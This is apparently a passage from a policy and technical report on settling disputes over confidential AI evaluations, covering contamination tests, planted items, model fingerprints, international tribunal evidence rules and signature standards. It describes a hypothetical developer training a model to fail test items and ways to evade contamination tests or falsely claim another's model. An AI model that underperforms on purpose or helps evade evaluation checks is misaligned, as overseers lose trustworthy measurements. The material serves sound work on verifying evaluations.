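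Anthropic also had logs of the search. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that Claude noticed the repeats while reading the DNA itself, and they link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is evidence of how the agents worked during those 21 hours, but not of what the model had learned in training. The match between the two findings is weak evidence of copying, because two groups searching the same viral DNA can find the same repeats. Other scientists also knew of related systems.

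According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took the work, and says he cannot demonstrate it. He thinks it more plausible that the search drew on considerable prior knowledge and human direction. Settling the question would require comparing Anthropic's training records with the team's unpublished drafts, which no outsider has been able to do. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Mestre has stopped using Claude.

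### Whether a model remembers the order of the items

Test items are easier to trace than a natural discovery because the institute can give them arbitrary features that nobody would reproduce by chance, such as a random order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test based on order. A language model gives every text a probability. If the list is exchangeable, meaning that every order of its items was equally likely, a model that has never seen it should not systematically give the original order a higher probability than other orders. A model that trained on the list may do so because it has memorized which item followed which.

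To run the test, the institute shuffles the list m times and counts the shuffles that the model finds more probable than the original. If there are k of them, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

Suppose the institute makes 99 shuffles and the model ranks the original order above all of them. Then k = 0 and p = 1/100. For a model that wasn't trained on the list, the original is like any other shuffle. It is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it ranks first 1% of the time. If the model ranked three shuffles above the original, p would be 4/100.

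With 99 shuffles, p can't fall below 0.01, and reaching 10^−11 would take about 100 billion shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore cut the list into blocks, typically 50. They shuffle the items within each block and measure how far the original order's score exceeds the average score of the shuffles. If the model has never seen the list, these differences should average out to zero. If the original order scores higher in nearly every block, that is about as unlikely to happen by chance as a coin landing heads on nearly every toss.

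To see how sensitive this is, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, most with about 1,000 items:

| Copies of a test set in the training data | Test sets | p-values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 × 10^−11 or lower |
| 50 or 100 | 4 | Too small for the computer to represent |

In another experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies. These results are old, and current models are much larger. Larger models memorise more, which should make the test more sensitive, but developers also remove repeated text from their training data, which should have the opposite effect.

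Early results on real models also conflicted. Oren and colleagues ran 38 tests on five open models and found little sign of leaked benchmarks. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. Even if none of the models had been trained on the benchmarks, 38 tests would produce at least one p-value that low about 4% of the time, so they treated the result with caution. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same method to multilingual benchmarks and found contamination in every open model it tested except one.

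Some of those findings may be real, but the guarantee doesn't hold if the questions weren't originally in random order. A model may assign a higher probability to a list that keeps similar questions together, even if it wasn't trained on that list. Oren and colleagues suspected this problem in at least 14 of the 57 files in the MMLU benchmark.

In a confidential evaluation, the parties can make sure that the order of the test items is random. The institute first commits to its items, then both sides generate the random numbers that set the order, and the institute commits to the shuffled list. This also protects the company, because a dishonest institute could otherwise try thousands of orders on the finished model and present the one to which the model gives the highest probability as the original. The test for leaked items needs the whole list and the model's exact probabilities, so the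 parties would have to run it in an enclave on the committed weights.

In the invented case, where the company wants a low score, the order test could expose a model trained to fail the items, because it measures whether the model has memorized the text, not whether it answers correctly. But the test is meant to detect accidental leaks of a list in its original form. A company that shuffled or reworded the items before training would probably pass, so a high p-value doesn't rule out training on the items.

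### Planting items that nobody could guess

A planted item is a fake test item with a random detail that a model could know only by having seen it. Suppose the institute writes five items about substances that don't exist, each with a batch number between 1 and 1,000. The parties prepare them as follows:

1. The institute commits to the wording of the five items and to a secret random string, r.
2. The company sends back a signed random string of its own, s.
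3. The institute hashes r and s together with the item's number, and uses the result to set each batch number.
4. It mixes the five items in with the real ones and commits to the whole test.

The company can't work out the batch numbers because it doesn't know r, and the institute can't choose them because it fixed r before it saw s. If the institute later suspects a leak, the panel tests which of the 1,000 numbers the model assigns the highest probability for each item. A model that was not trained on the items has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right on each. It would get at least two of the five right about once in 100,000 tries, and all five right about once in 10^15 tries.

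Without the earlier commitment, this evidence would prove nothing to the panel. The institute could prompt the finished model to find the batch numbers it produces most often, write items to match, and claim to have planted them months before. The commitment prevents this by fixing the numbers before the alleged leak. The company's string is also needed because models produce some numbers more often than others even without a leak, and the institute could otherwise have chosen those numbers.

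Planted items are also convenient to reveal, because when the institute opens five leaves of its Merkle tree, along with r, it discloses only fictional chemistry. A planted item could have helped the Copenhagen team too. If its drafts had contained an invented detail, fixed in advance, and a later version of Claude had reproduced it, the team would have had evidence that no virus could explain. If Claude had not reproduced it, the question would have stayed open, because models can't reproduce everything they train on.

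The probability, however small, covers only a match by coincidence. A match shows that the planted items reached the model, but not who put them there. The institute could post them on an obscure website and wait for the company's software to collect them for training, or one of the institute's contractors could have leaked them. The institute can plant different items in each copy of the test to learn which copy leaked, but it knows the contents of every copy and could leak any of them itself. Planted items therefore don't provide defamation-freeness, even when the probability is calculated correctly.

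### Registering a claim to a model

The company, in turn, worries that someone took its weights. Suppose the institute's state releases a model a year after the test, and the company suspects it is a copy of its own with some further training. The company can check whether the new model shares peculiarities with its own. Comparing hashes won't help, since even slight retraining changes the hash.

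Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, describe two ways to do this. A watermark is a set of odd inputs with wrong answers that the owner deliberately trains into the model. A fingerprint uses peculiarities that the model already has, so the owner doesn't need to change it. In both cases the owner keeps a list of inputs and expected answers, called a trigger set, and publishes a timestamped commitment to the list and the model. If the owner later accuses someone, the judge makes four checks:

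1. The owner's model gives the expected answers.
2. The suspect model gives enough of them to pass a threshold.
3. The commitment matches the owner's name, model and trigger set.
4. The commitment is older than any that the suspect made for its own model.

The judge can query the suspect model through its ordinary public service, so the suspect does not have to cooperate. However, the judge needs the owner's weights for the first and third checks. In a dispute between states, an enclave would have to run those checks for the panel.

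The timestamp prevents a simple fraud in which someone finds inputs that a rival's finished model answers oddly, then claims to have planted them. Even if the claim is genuine and a suspect model gives the planted answers, that wouldn't prove anyone copied the weights, because distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can also pass them on.

### Claiming a model that someone else built

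A dishonest accuser can pass all four checks against a model unrelated to its own. The attack uses adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model answer wrongly. An input that misleads one model often misleads others trained on similar data. The accuser searches for inputs that should mislead almost any model of a certain kind, registers them as its fingerprint, and waits for a competitor to release a model of that kind. The fingerprint's timestamp is genuine and predates the competitor's model.

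Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes and tested the attack on five well-known ones, and false claims succeeded against all five in realistic configurations. The falsely accused models included the one behind Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service, which the accuser could not inspect. The accuser needed data similar to the accused model's training data. The tests used image models, so the success rates don't carry over directly to language models. The weakness in the procedure does carry over, because a commitment shows when the accuser chose the trigger set but not how they chose it.

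A stricter threshold gives some protection against false claims. Suppose that independent models match up to 8% of an honest trigger set, while known copies match at least 60%. A judge who sets the threshold just above 8% will catch nearly every thief but convict many innocent developers. A threshold of 60% makes false claims harder, but a thief can retrain a copy until it falls below that level. Liu and colleagues think a threshold between the two is the most sensible. The judge has to set it before any claim arrives, by training several independent models and making several copies. A panel could do this for small image classifiers, but hardly for frontier language models.

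*FIT-Print* (2025) found the same weakness in three fingerprinting methods. After its attacks, independent models looked about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did, or closer. The paper proposes a targeted fingerprint, which has to match a signature chosen in advance, so general resemblance between two models' outputs no longer counts as a match.

Random numbers would probably help with watermarks too, as they do with planted items. The company first commits to 100 unusual questions, each with ten possible answers. Both sides' random strings then determine which answer to each question the company must train into its model. Because the required answers are random, a dishonest accuser gains nothing by choosing questions that mislead every model in the same way. An independent model would match about ten of the 100 answers, and would match 40 or more less than once in ten trillion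 tries. A threshold of 40 would still detect a copy if the thief's retraining erased half of the watermark. As with planted items, the company must not be able to slip the questions and answers into the other side's training data.

### From a suspicious result to a finding

A p-value is the chance that a model that had not trained on the leaked items would produce a result at least as extreme, which is different from the chance that the accused developer is innocent. Suppose that a panel tests 1,000 models, ten of which trained on leaked items, and flags every result of 0.01 or lower. If the test catches eight of the ten, it will also flag about ten of the other 990, so fewer than half of the flagged models will have trained on leaked items. A threshold of one in a billion would remove nearly all the false alarms due to chance, but the test would still flag a model that picked up the items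 from a public website, even if its developer did not cheat.

The agreement should therefore specify in advance the test, the limit and the number of attempts, so that an accuser can't run 100 tests and report the best one. The panel can then state an error rate that both sides accept. It can use a positive result to open an inquiry, but it will seldom have grounds to convict on that result alone, whatever standard of proof it applies.

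If the panel suspects that someone copied weights, it can order both parties to load their models into an enclave that compares the weights directly and reports only whether one model derives from the other. A lightly retrained copy would still have billions of weights close to the original's. The software would have to account for reordering, because a thief could rearrange the network's internal units without changing its answers. A match would be much stronger evidence than a fingerprint, though it wouldn't identify who took the weights.

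If test items leaked, the panel may not need to find anyone guilty, because it can cancel the score and order a retest with new items. The retest takes the institute some work, but the company gains no advantage from any items it memorised.

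## How international tribunals treat evidence they cannot see in full

The panel in the hypothetical case must rule even though one state withholds the model and the other withholds the test items. Tribunals faced this problem long before cryptography could help. Some ruled on the remaining evidence, and others let a few people read the secret material under guard.

### Secrets on both sides of the Corfu Channel

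On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines off the coast of Albania, and 44 men died. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, had to decide whether Albania was responsible and whether Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty by sending the ships.

Britain kept secret a set of naval orders known as XCU. Albania argued that the ships had orders to observe its coastal defences, and a British commander's report on those defences referred to XCU. When the judges asked for the documents, Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses wouldn't answer questions about them. Neither the judges nor Albania learned what the orders contained. The Court drew no conclusion from the refusal. It looked at what the ships had done, noted that they had not reacted with force even after the explosions,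 and found by 14 votes to 2 that the passage was lawful.

In the Corfu Channel case, Britain asked the International Court of Justice to hold Albania responsible for mines that had damaged two British warships in Albanian waters. Britain's main witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, said he had seen crews load mines onto two Yugoslav ships shortly before the explosions. The Court held that this did not prove that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's help, because such a grave charge required more certainty. But it allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence" to show that Albania had known of the minefield, because a state's exclusive control over its territory often prevents a victim from getting direct proof of what happened there. The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt, and Albania's control of its waters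 did not by itself shift the burden of proof.

The circumstantial evidence was strong. Albania watched the strait so closely that it had fired towards passing ships. Laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, and the nearest one was 500 metres from the shore. By 11 votes to 5, the Court held Albania responsible, because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships.

The company controls its weights at least as completely as Albania controlled its coast, so the institute could ask for the same flexibility. The jump from 12% correct answers in the test to 60% on the public service would be one piece of circumstantial evidence. The institute would still have to rule out innocent explanations, such as a later update to the model, perhaps with release records or staff testimony.

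Britain had also seized evidence. Three weeks after the explosions, it swept the channel against Albania's wishes, arguing that the culprits might otherwise remove the mines. The Court unanimously found that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty, but still relied on the mines it recovered to explain the explosions. Similarly, if the institute broke into the company's servers and copied the weights, a tribunal might condemn the break-in but still accept the weights as evidence.

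### Blacked-out minutes in Bosnia v. Serbia

Bosnia later sued Serbia for genocide during the war of 1992 to 1995. Some of the most important documents were minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, a body of Yugoslavia's political and military leaders. Serbia had blacked out parts of the minutes as military secrets. According to History News Network's *Court ruled for Serbia in genocide case without seeing full war archive*, judges and lawyers at the separate war crimes tribunal in The Hague could read the full text, and people who had seen the hidden pages called them incriminating.

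The International Court of Justice (2007) saw only the redacted minutes. It refused both of Bosnia's requests for the full text, noting that Bosnia had extensive other evidence, especially from the war crimes tribunal. Bosnia also asked the Court to shift part of the burden of proof to Serbia. The Court replied only that it had noted Bosnia's suggestion that the Court might draw its own conclusions. IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* reports that the Court's vice-president, Awn Shawkat al-Khasawneh, criticised its handling of the redacted minutes in a dissent.

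*World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007) reports that the Court found Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica and had not cooperated fully with the war crimes tribunal, but did not hold it directly responsible for committing genocide.

Something similar could happen in an AI dispute if a domestic regulator had inspected the company's records but the panel had not. The two states should specify in their agreement which records the panel can demand and what it may conclude if a party refuses to produce them.

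### Graver charges need stronger proof

Bosnia argued that it only had to show that its claims were more likely true than not, because it was alleging a treaty breach and not a crime. Serbia argued for proof that left no room for reasonable doubt. The International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence for the charge of genocide. For the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide, it required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation". The Court did not express either standard as a percentage.

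In both cases the accuser lost on the most serious charge and won on a lesser one. Britain failed to prove that Albania had helped lay the mines but did prove that it hadn't warned the ships. An AI agreement should therefore include modest duties, such as keeping logs and depositing signed hashes on the day of the test. If the company failed to deposit its records, the institute could then prove that breach without having to prove that the company had deliberately swapped the model.

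A valid certificate of cheating would probably meet even the highest standard of proof, but it only identifies a signing key. The ICJ applied the same standard to attribution, the link between the act and the state. If the institute's government accused the company's government of ordering the fraud, it would need separate evidence of the order.

The ICJ also ranks evidence by origin. It is cautious about material that a party prepared specially for the case, or that comes from a single source. It prefers records from the time of the events, evidence from people with direct knowledge, and statements by a state's representative that go against that state's interests. By these criteria, a signed transcript is good evidence, because the company signed it during the test and had no reason to incriminate itself, but a list of 50 questions and answers that the institute typed up after it became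 suspicious is poor evidence.

### Locked rooms at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) allows selected people to read the secrets. Its disputes over subsidies to the aircraft makers Boeing and Airbus involved prices and costs that each company wanted to hide from the other. In one of them, the European Union challenged tax breaks that Washington State had given to Boeing. The procedures in the WTO's *United States – Conditional Tax Incentives for Large Civil Aircraft* set two levels of secrecy:

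- *Business confidential information* is unpublished information that could harm a company if it came out. Approved officials and outside advisers from both sides could read it at secure sites. Other interested governments could each send up to five people to read what the first written submissions contained, and those people could take only handwritten notes.
- *Highly sensitive business information* includes actual prices, sales campaigns, forecasts and production costs. Each side could approve at most 30 officials and 20 outside advisers to see it. Other governments could not see it at all.

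The WTO panel and its authorised staff read the most sensitive data in a designated secure location, on computers with no network connection. They could print it only on coloured paper and had to lock up or destroy the printouts after each session.

The WTO panel could publish conclusions based on confidential data but not the data itself. Neither side could classify a general legal conclusion as confidential, for example that the hidden figures proved price undercutting. In 2016 the panel found that one of the tax breaks was a prohibited subsidy, and the Appellate Body reversed that finding in 2017. In another Boeing case, the WTO's *United States – Measures Affecting Trade in Large Civil Aircraft* (2019) has marks wherever the editors removed confidential data.

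These rules would suit an AI company's release records or its contracts with a cloud provider, but they would be a poor fit for test items, which would no longer be useful as a test once 50 people on the company's side had read them. The rules also rely on people keeping their word. In 2013, a WTO panel in an aircraft dispute had to rule on a European complaint that the United States had gained unauthorised access to protected data.

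Protection can also weaken on appeal. In a 1999 case about Canadian aircraft subsidies, Brazil's appeal papers quoted information that Canada had earlier designated as confidential. Both countries asked the WTO's Appellate Body to continue the special procedures for protecting such information, but it refused because it considered the general duty of confidentiality sufficient. The European Communities had objected to the procedures partly because they would let another government inspect a safe inside a diplomatic mission. Two states that plan to store secrets in their embassies should agree beforehand on whether such inspections are allowed.

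Canada had also withheld financing data in this case. The Government of Canada's *Dispute Settlement* pointed other members to the Appellate Body's ruling that WTO panels may draw adverse inferences when a member refuses to provide such data.

### A neutral reader in arbitration

In arbitration, one neutral person can read secret evidence for the tribunal. The International Bar Association publishes rules on evidence in international arbitration, which it last revised in 2020. These rules bind the parties only if the parties or the tribunal adopt them, but many tribunals use them as guidelines.

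Under these rules, a party may refuse to produce a document because it contains trade secrets or because a government has classified it. The tribunal decides whether the reason is compelling. If it cannot decide without reading the document but thinks it should not read it, it may in exceptional cases appoint an independent expert, bound to secrecy, to read the document and report on the objection. If the tribunal upholds the objection, the expert may not reveal the contents to the tribunal or the other side. If a party withholds a document without a good explanation, the tribunal may also infer that the document would have hurt that party's case.

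Under the rules, the expert advises on disclosure, so the company and the institute would have to agree to extend that role. They could let the expert read ten disputed items and tell the panel whether any has more than one defensible answer. A zero-knowledge proof can't settle that question, because it requires judgement.

The 2020 revision also lets a tribunal exclude illegally obtained evidence. An institute that stole the weights would therefore be more likely to have its evidence excluded in arbitration than Britain was in 1949.

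### Experts for judges who can't follow the mathematics

Parties usually bring their own experts, and the tribunal can appoint more. In Corfu Channel, Britain called naval officers who testified as both witnesses and experts, and Albania called a Bulgarian captain and a French rear admiral. The two sides still disagreed on technical points, so the International Court of Justice appointed three naval officers of its own, from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands. Their first report was not entirely conclusive, and the Court sent them to the coast to check it.

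Two of the Court's three experts visited the site. On a moonless night, with both sides' experts watching, they had a blacked-out motor ship sail past an Albanian lookout post. They could hear the engine from 1,800 metres away and see the ship from about 1,900. They concluded that lookouts keeping a normal watch in normal weather must have noticed the minelaying, and the Court gave this conclusion great weight. In his dissent, Judge Zoričić objected that nobody knew which night the mines were laid or what the weather had been.

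Zoričić could make that objection because a boat passing in the dark is easy to picture, but few judges could spot the equivalent gap in a circuit of 200 million gates. A judge can run the software that accepts or rejects a zero-knowledge proof, but needs an expert to check whether the circuit implements the agreed marking rule. Google's verifier accepted a false proof, which shows how important that check can be. If the two sides' experts disagree, the judge may end up believing whichever one seems more trustworthy.

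An experiment would reduce this dependence. The panel's own experts could prepare 20 mock evaluations, secretly cheat in ten of them, and ask each side's experts to apply the disputed method to all 20. The panel would understand the result without following the mathematics. Twenty trials are too few to show that an error rate is tiny, but they could expose a method that doesn't work or an expert who overstates what it can do.

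All these experts might need access to secrets. The WTO's procedures give experts appointed by a panel the same access to confidential information as its staff, if the panel thinks they need it.

### Whether an electronic signature counts abroad

Nearly all the evidence in an AI evaluation depends on electronic signatures, so the panel also needs a legal reason to accept them. The usual starting point is two model laws from UNCITRAL, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law. The 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce bars courts from excluding a record merely because it is electronic. The 2001 Model Law on Electronic Signatures treats a signature as reliable if the signing key was linked to and controlled by the signatory alone, and if anyone can detect later changes to the signature and, where it matters, to the text.

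The 2001 law also covers foreign signatures. A foreign certificate, which links a key to its owner, has the same legal effect as a domestic one if it is substantially as reliable. The parties can agree to accept particular kinds of signature or certificate, and this agreement normally holds across borders. A signatory who knows that someone has compromised the key must make reasonable efforts to warn people who might rely on it.

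Model laws have no force until a state enacts them, and states can change the text when they do. A 2005 United Nations convention on electronic communications in international contracts binds the states that have joined it. It would help with a contract between the company and the institute, but not with a treaty between their governments. The two states should therefore specify in their agreement which signature methods count, alongside the rules for the key registry.

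### Yes-or-no devices and split samples

Arms control inspectors have long worked with objects they may not examine freely. In the late 1990s the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed measuring systems for plutonium from nuclear weapons. A detector takes detailed readings inside a closed system, a computer compares them with agreed limits, and the inspector sees only a green or a red light. Unlike the zero-knowledge warhead test, these systems do take secret readings, but an "information barrier" hides them from the inspector.

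The barrier creates the same problem as an enclave. The host worries that the device will leak the readings, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged the light. Each therefore wants to examine the device and doesn't want the other to be alone with it afterwards. The three partners built and demonstrated prototypes but never put the system into routine use.

Baker and colleagues suggest that compliance tests for AI should likewise start with yes-or-no results, and warn that even a few kilobytes of output could reveal an algorithm or a little training data.

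The Chemical Weapons Convention guards against a biased or careless laboratory. At least two designated laboratories must analyse any samples that inspectors send away. The inspected state may keep part of each sample to run its own tests. Laboratories must pass regular proficiency tests to keep their status, and they receive control samples alongside the real ones.

Control samples can cause confusion if only part of the result becomes public. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Russia's foreign minister said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical, BZ. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) explained that the organisation's own laboratory had prepared a control sample containing a precursor of BZ.

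An AI adjudicator could send a disputed log to several institutes in different countries and include some logs with known faults. Digital evidence is easier to split than soil, since every laboratory gets an identical copy. But each additional copy of a secret increases the risk of theft, so this would work best for records that contain only hashes and signatures.

### Who could decide an AI case

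No treaty body exists for disputes over AI evaluations. The three most plausible models differ mainly in where their power comes from:

| | Arbitral panel | Technical secretariat | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of power | Consent of both sides | A new treaty | The EU's AI Act |
| Access to the model | Whatever the agreement allows | Whatever the treaty allows | Can demand it for general-purpose models on the EU market |
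| Usual result | A binding ruling | A factual report to member states | Fines or market restrictions |
| Main weakness | Starts work after the dispute arises | Takes years to set up | Answers to only one group of states |

The Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model, or appoint independent experts to test it, through its public interface or with access to the source code. It can restrict or recall a model, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for refusing access, a power the ICJ did not have over Britain or Serbia.

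But the Commission enforces European law, so it couldn't rule on a treaty between two other states. The powers apply to companies that provide models, so they wouldn't help a company that accused a foreign government's institute of rewriting test items. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to accept the Commission as neutral.

A technical secretariat like the OPCW's could be present during the test, when much of the evidence has to be recorded. It could keep the registry of keys, receive the signed hashes and help choose random numbers. An arbitral panel is easier to set up, and each side can help choose its members, but the enclave may no longer exist when the panel first meets. The most practical arrangement for two states is probably a small permanent staff to collect the evidence and a separate panel to rule on accusations, so that the staff don't judge the quality of their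 own work.

### What to do when the evidence is ambiguous

Much of the evidence will be suspicious but inconclusive. Baker and colleagues list five responses, in increasing order of severity:

1. Ask for clarification. Arms control treaties have used permanent consultative commissions for this, where experts from both sides discuss misunderstandings and technical violations.
2. Investigate the suspicious activity more closely, for instance by checking more random samples.
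3. Use more intrusive methods. The tests could output more than a yes or a no, or people could inspect the records directly, starting with the accused party's own employees.
4. Pause some or all of the accused party's AI computing in an emergency, which could have a high economic cost.
5. Impose part of a penalty, or impose it with a certain probability, so that nobody gains by committing many small, ambiguous violations.

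The staff could handle the first two responses, since neither requires a finding of guilt. The third would need rules agreed in advance, because it gradually reduces the secrecy that made the test acceptable.

Partial penalties are harder to reconcile with how the ICJ treats grave charges. If the panel imposed 30% of the penalty on a company that it thought had probably not cheated, it would be punishing a party it could not convict. Partial penalties would also give a dishonest institute a reason to manufacture suspicion, since weak evidence would be enough to harm the company. A safer way to deter repeated ambiguity is to penalise the lesser breaches that cause it, such as missing logs or late signatures, because the panel can establish those.

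## Evidence formats an adjudicator of AI evaluations could accept

No treaty or published standard defines what counts as proof in a dispute over a confidential AI evaluation, so this section proposes a scheme. Its cryptographic methods and most of its data formats already exist, but the list of prior agreements, the case file, the time limits and the suggested rulings are new and untested. It assumes that a small permanent staff collects the evidence and a separate panel rules on accusations.

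### Six kinds of evidence compared

| Evidence | What it establishes | Whom the panel must trust | What it reveals | What the panel runs | How it could frame someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory signatures | One key signed two incompatible statements | The key registry | The two statements | Signature checks and a comparison | Stolen key; same weights saved in another file format |
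| Attested record | Which software, model and items produced a score | The chip maker | Hashes and the score | Signature and hash checks | Attestation forged with a key from a real chip |
| PVC certificate | The party that prepared the copies tampered with one | The key registry | Nothing about the accuser's secret | A replay of one copy | Stolen key; replay software that differs from the agreed version |
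| Bisection record | Which side got one disputed step wrong | Nobody, if the arithmetic is exact | The data in that step | One step | Honest chips that round differently |
| Zero-knowledge proof | One stated fact about hidden data | Whoever wrote the circuit and ran any secret setup | Only that fact | A verifier program | Faulty circuit; leaked setup secret; stolen key |
| Statistical test | A result is unlikely to be chance | Whoever chose the sample and the threshold | Often the items tested | A short calculation | Repeated attempts until a false alarm appears |

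Contradictory signatures are easy to check and don't depend on a chip maker or the author of a circuit, so an accuser that has them should file them first. A careful cheater won't leave any, and PVC certificates and bisection records suit only some computations, so most cases would probably depend on an attested record or a zero-knowledge proof. Statistical tests should be used only to open an inquiry.

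A stolen key could defeat several of these formats, so the rules on registering keys and dating signatures probably matter more than the choice between formats.

The accuser would submit one signed case file. It would identify the test session and the rule allegedly broken, and would contain the evidence, proof of when each statement was signed, and the hash of the agreed checking program. The program would return "proved", "not proved" or "unreadable". After a "not proved" result, the accuser could return with better evidence before the deadline, so the result would not be an acquittal.

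### What the parties must agree before the test

- *Keys.* Each party registers a new public key for the session and names the official who controls it. It must report a theft within a day of discovering it.
- *Model.* The company commits to one exact file, together with the settings for running it. Both sides approve a list of chips and software versions.
- *Items.* The institute commits to a bank of items and their answers. The parties draw the test from it at random after the company has committed to its model.
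- *Code.* Both sides sign the hash of every program in the enclave and list any parts that one side has hidden.
- *Scoring rule.* The rule is a program, with sample answers and their correct marks. The samples include awkward answers such as "B or C".
- *Encoding.* There is only one permitted way to write each message, down to the byte. {"score":120} and {"score": 120} mean the same thing, but the extra space gives them different hashes.
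- *Broken chips.* The parties decide what happens to old attestations if researchers later find a flaw in the chip that signed them.

The agreement also needs deadlines. Each side could have two days to object to the records deposited on the day of the test, and 30 days to answer a later challenge. An accuser might have to file within a year of discovering the problem and within five years of the test. The institute in the invented case needed four months just to notice a problem, so a very short limit would reward cheaters who avoided detection for a while. But a long limit forces both sides to keep secrets and old software for years.

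Someone also has to keep the openings, meaning the salts and secret files that open the commitments. A party could lose them by accident, or on purpose to avoid a check. The institute could deposit its salts with the staff. At two 32-byte salts per item, the salts for 1,000 items take up only 64 kilobytes, and alone they reveal nothing about the items.

The weights are too valuable to hand over, so the company could keep an encrypted copy in its own building, in a case with the staff's tamper-evident seal. If the copy disappeared, the panel could find that the company had failed to preserve evidence, without deciding what the weights would have shown.

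In Bicakci's design for grant scoring, the agency signs its list of approved hashes when it adopts its policy and stores the list in a public log. The agency therefore can't redefine the "correct" model after a complaint. The two states could log their whole agreement in the same way.

### Standards for attestations and signed records

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has published much of what a case file needs. Its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* separates three roles. In an AI dispute, an attester (the enclave) would produce evidence about itself, a verifier (the staff) would appraise that evidence under a set policy, and a relying party (the panel) would use the result to make a decision. The panel would not have to read raw data from a chip, but the staff should keep that data so that each side's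 experts can repeat the appraisal.

*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) defines a common format for an attester's claims, such as the verifier's random number and the software measurements. It has been a Proposed Standard, the entry level of the IETF's standards track, since April 2025. A common format would help when a test runs on chips from two makers, but the parties would still have to define their own fields for a model's hash or a test score. Bicakci names shared formats for attestations and lists of approved hashes as future work.

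COSE, an IETF format for signing compact binary data, is the natural choice for the signed messages. A COSE signature covers the payload and the protected header but not the unprotected header. If the company's software put the session number in the unprotected header, a dishonest institute could change the number and the signature would still verify. All the context a signature needs therefore has to go in the payload or the protected header.

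The panel also needs to know when a party signed. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe a log that works somewhat like a notary:

1. A party sends the log a signed statement. If the content is secret, the statement contains only its hash.
2. The log's operator checks the signature and applies its admission rules, which are themselves in the log.
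3. The operator adds the statement to a record that nobody can reorder or delete from without detection.
4. The party gets a signed receipt, which anyone can check without contacting the operator.

*CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) specifies the receipts. Both documents became Proposed Standards in June 2026. The log was designed for software supply chains, but Birkholz and colleagues expect it to work for other goods too. They also warn that the timing of entries can reveal the order in which someone built and signed things, even if the log holds only hashes. This is partly an advantage in an evaluation, because it makes unreported test runs easier to notice.

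A dishonest log operator might show the company one history and the institute another. Each state could therefore run its own log and the staff could run a third, and a statement would count only if it had receipts from at least two of them. Neither state could then block or backdate a record on its own. A timestamp from an outside authority would be a further check on dates, and *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Header Parameter for Timestamp Tokens* (Birkholz, Fossati and Riechert, 2026) defines how a COSE message can carry one.

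Verifiable Credentials is a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) format for signed claims about people and organisations. Version 2.0 became a W3C recommendation in May 2025. The format would suit the key registry, where an entry might state that a key belongs to the institute until a given date. COSE seems better for the test messages because the attestation and receipt formats already work with it.

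Zero-knowledge proofs are the least settled part. ZKProof, an open group of researchers and companies, publishes reference material, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has worked with it, but no standard is in wide use. The states would have to name an exact proof system and version. An earlier survey, which Scaramuzza and colleagues summarise, found five properties that matter when choosing one:

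- It produces a proof without a live conversation.
- It needs no secret setup.
- It describes computations in a standard form.
- Its proofs are short and quick to check.
- It resists quantum computers.

Groth16, which Google used, has very short proofs, but it requires a secret setup and is not resistant to quantum attacks. Short proofs are probably the least important of the five properties for an adjudicator, since a tribunal can easily store a file of several hundred megabytes.

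### Signatures that must last for decades

A forger who could break today's signatures in 2040 could fake a message from 2026. This risk became more pressing in early December 2026. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. On 5 December, OpenAI published a joint statement with Anthropic disclosing that each company had found mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography used online. According to the statement, these flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that both companies had planned to change their own systems several years later.

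NIST's timetable is slower. According to slides by Regenscheid (2026), NIST has proposed discouraging the older RSA and elliptic-curve signature methods after 2030 and forbidding them after 2035. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page still lists that plan as a draft from November 2024. A new evaluation scheme has no old equipment to support, so its designers have little reason to start with the older methods.

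The obvious replacement is ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards. IETF's *ML-DSA for JSON Object Signing and Encryption (JOSE)* (2026) specifies how to use it in COSE and became a Proposed Standard in May. ML-DSA signatures are larger than RSA-3072 signatures. Regenscheid gives 2,420 bytes for the smallest version of ML-DSA and 384 for RSA-3072. The signatures for a session of 2,003 messages would still take up a trivial amount of space, about 4.8 megabytes instead of 0.8.

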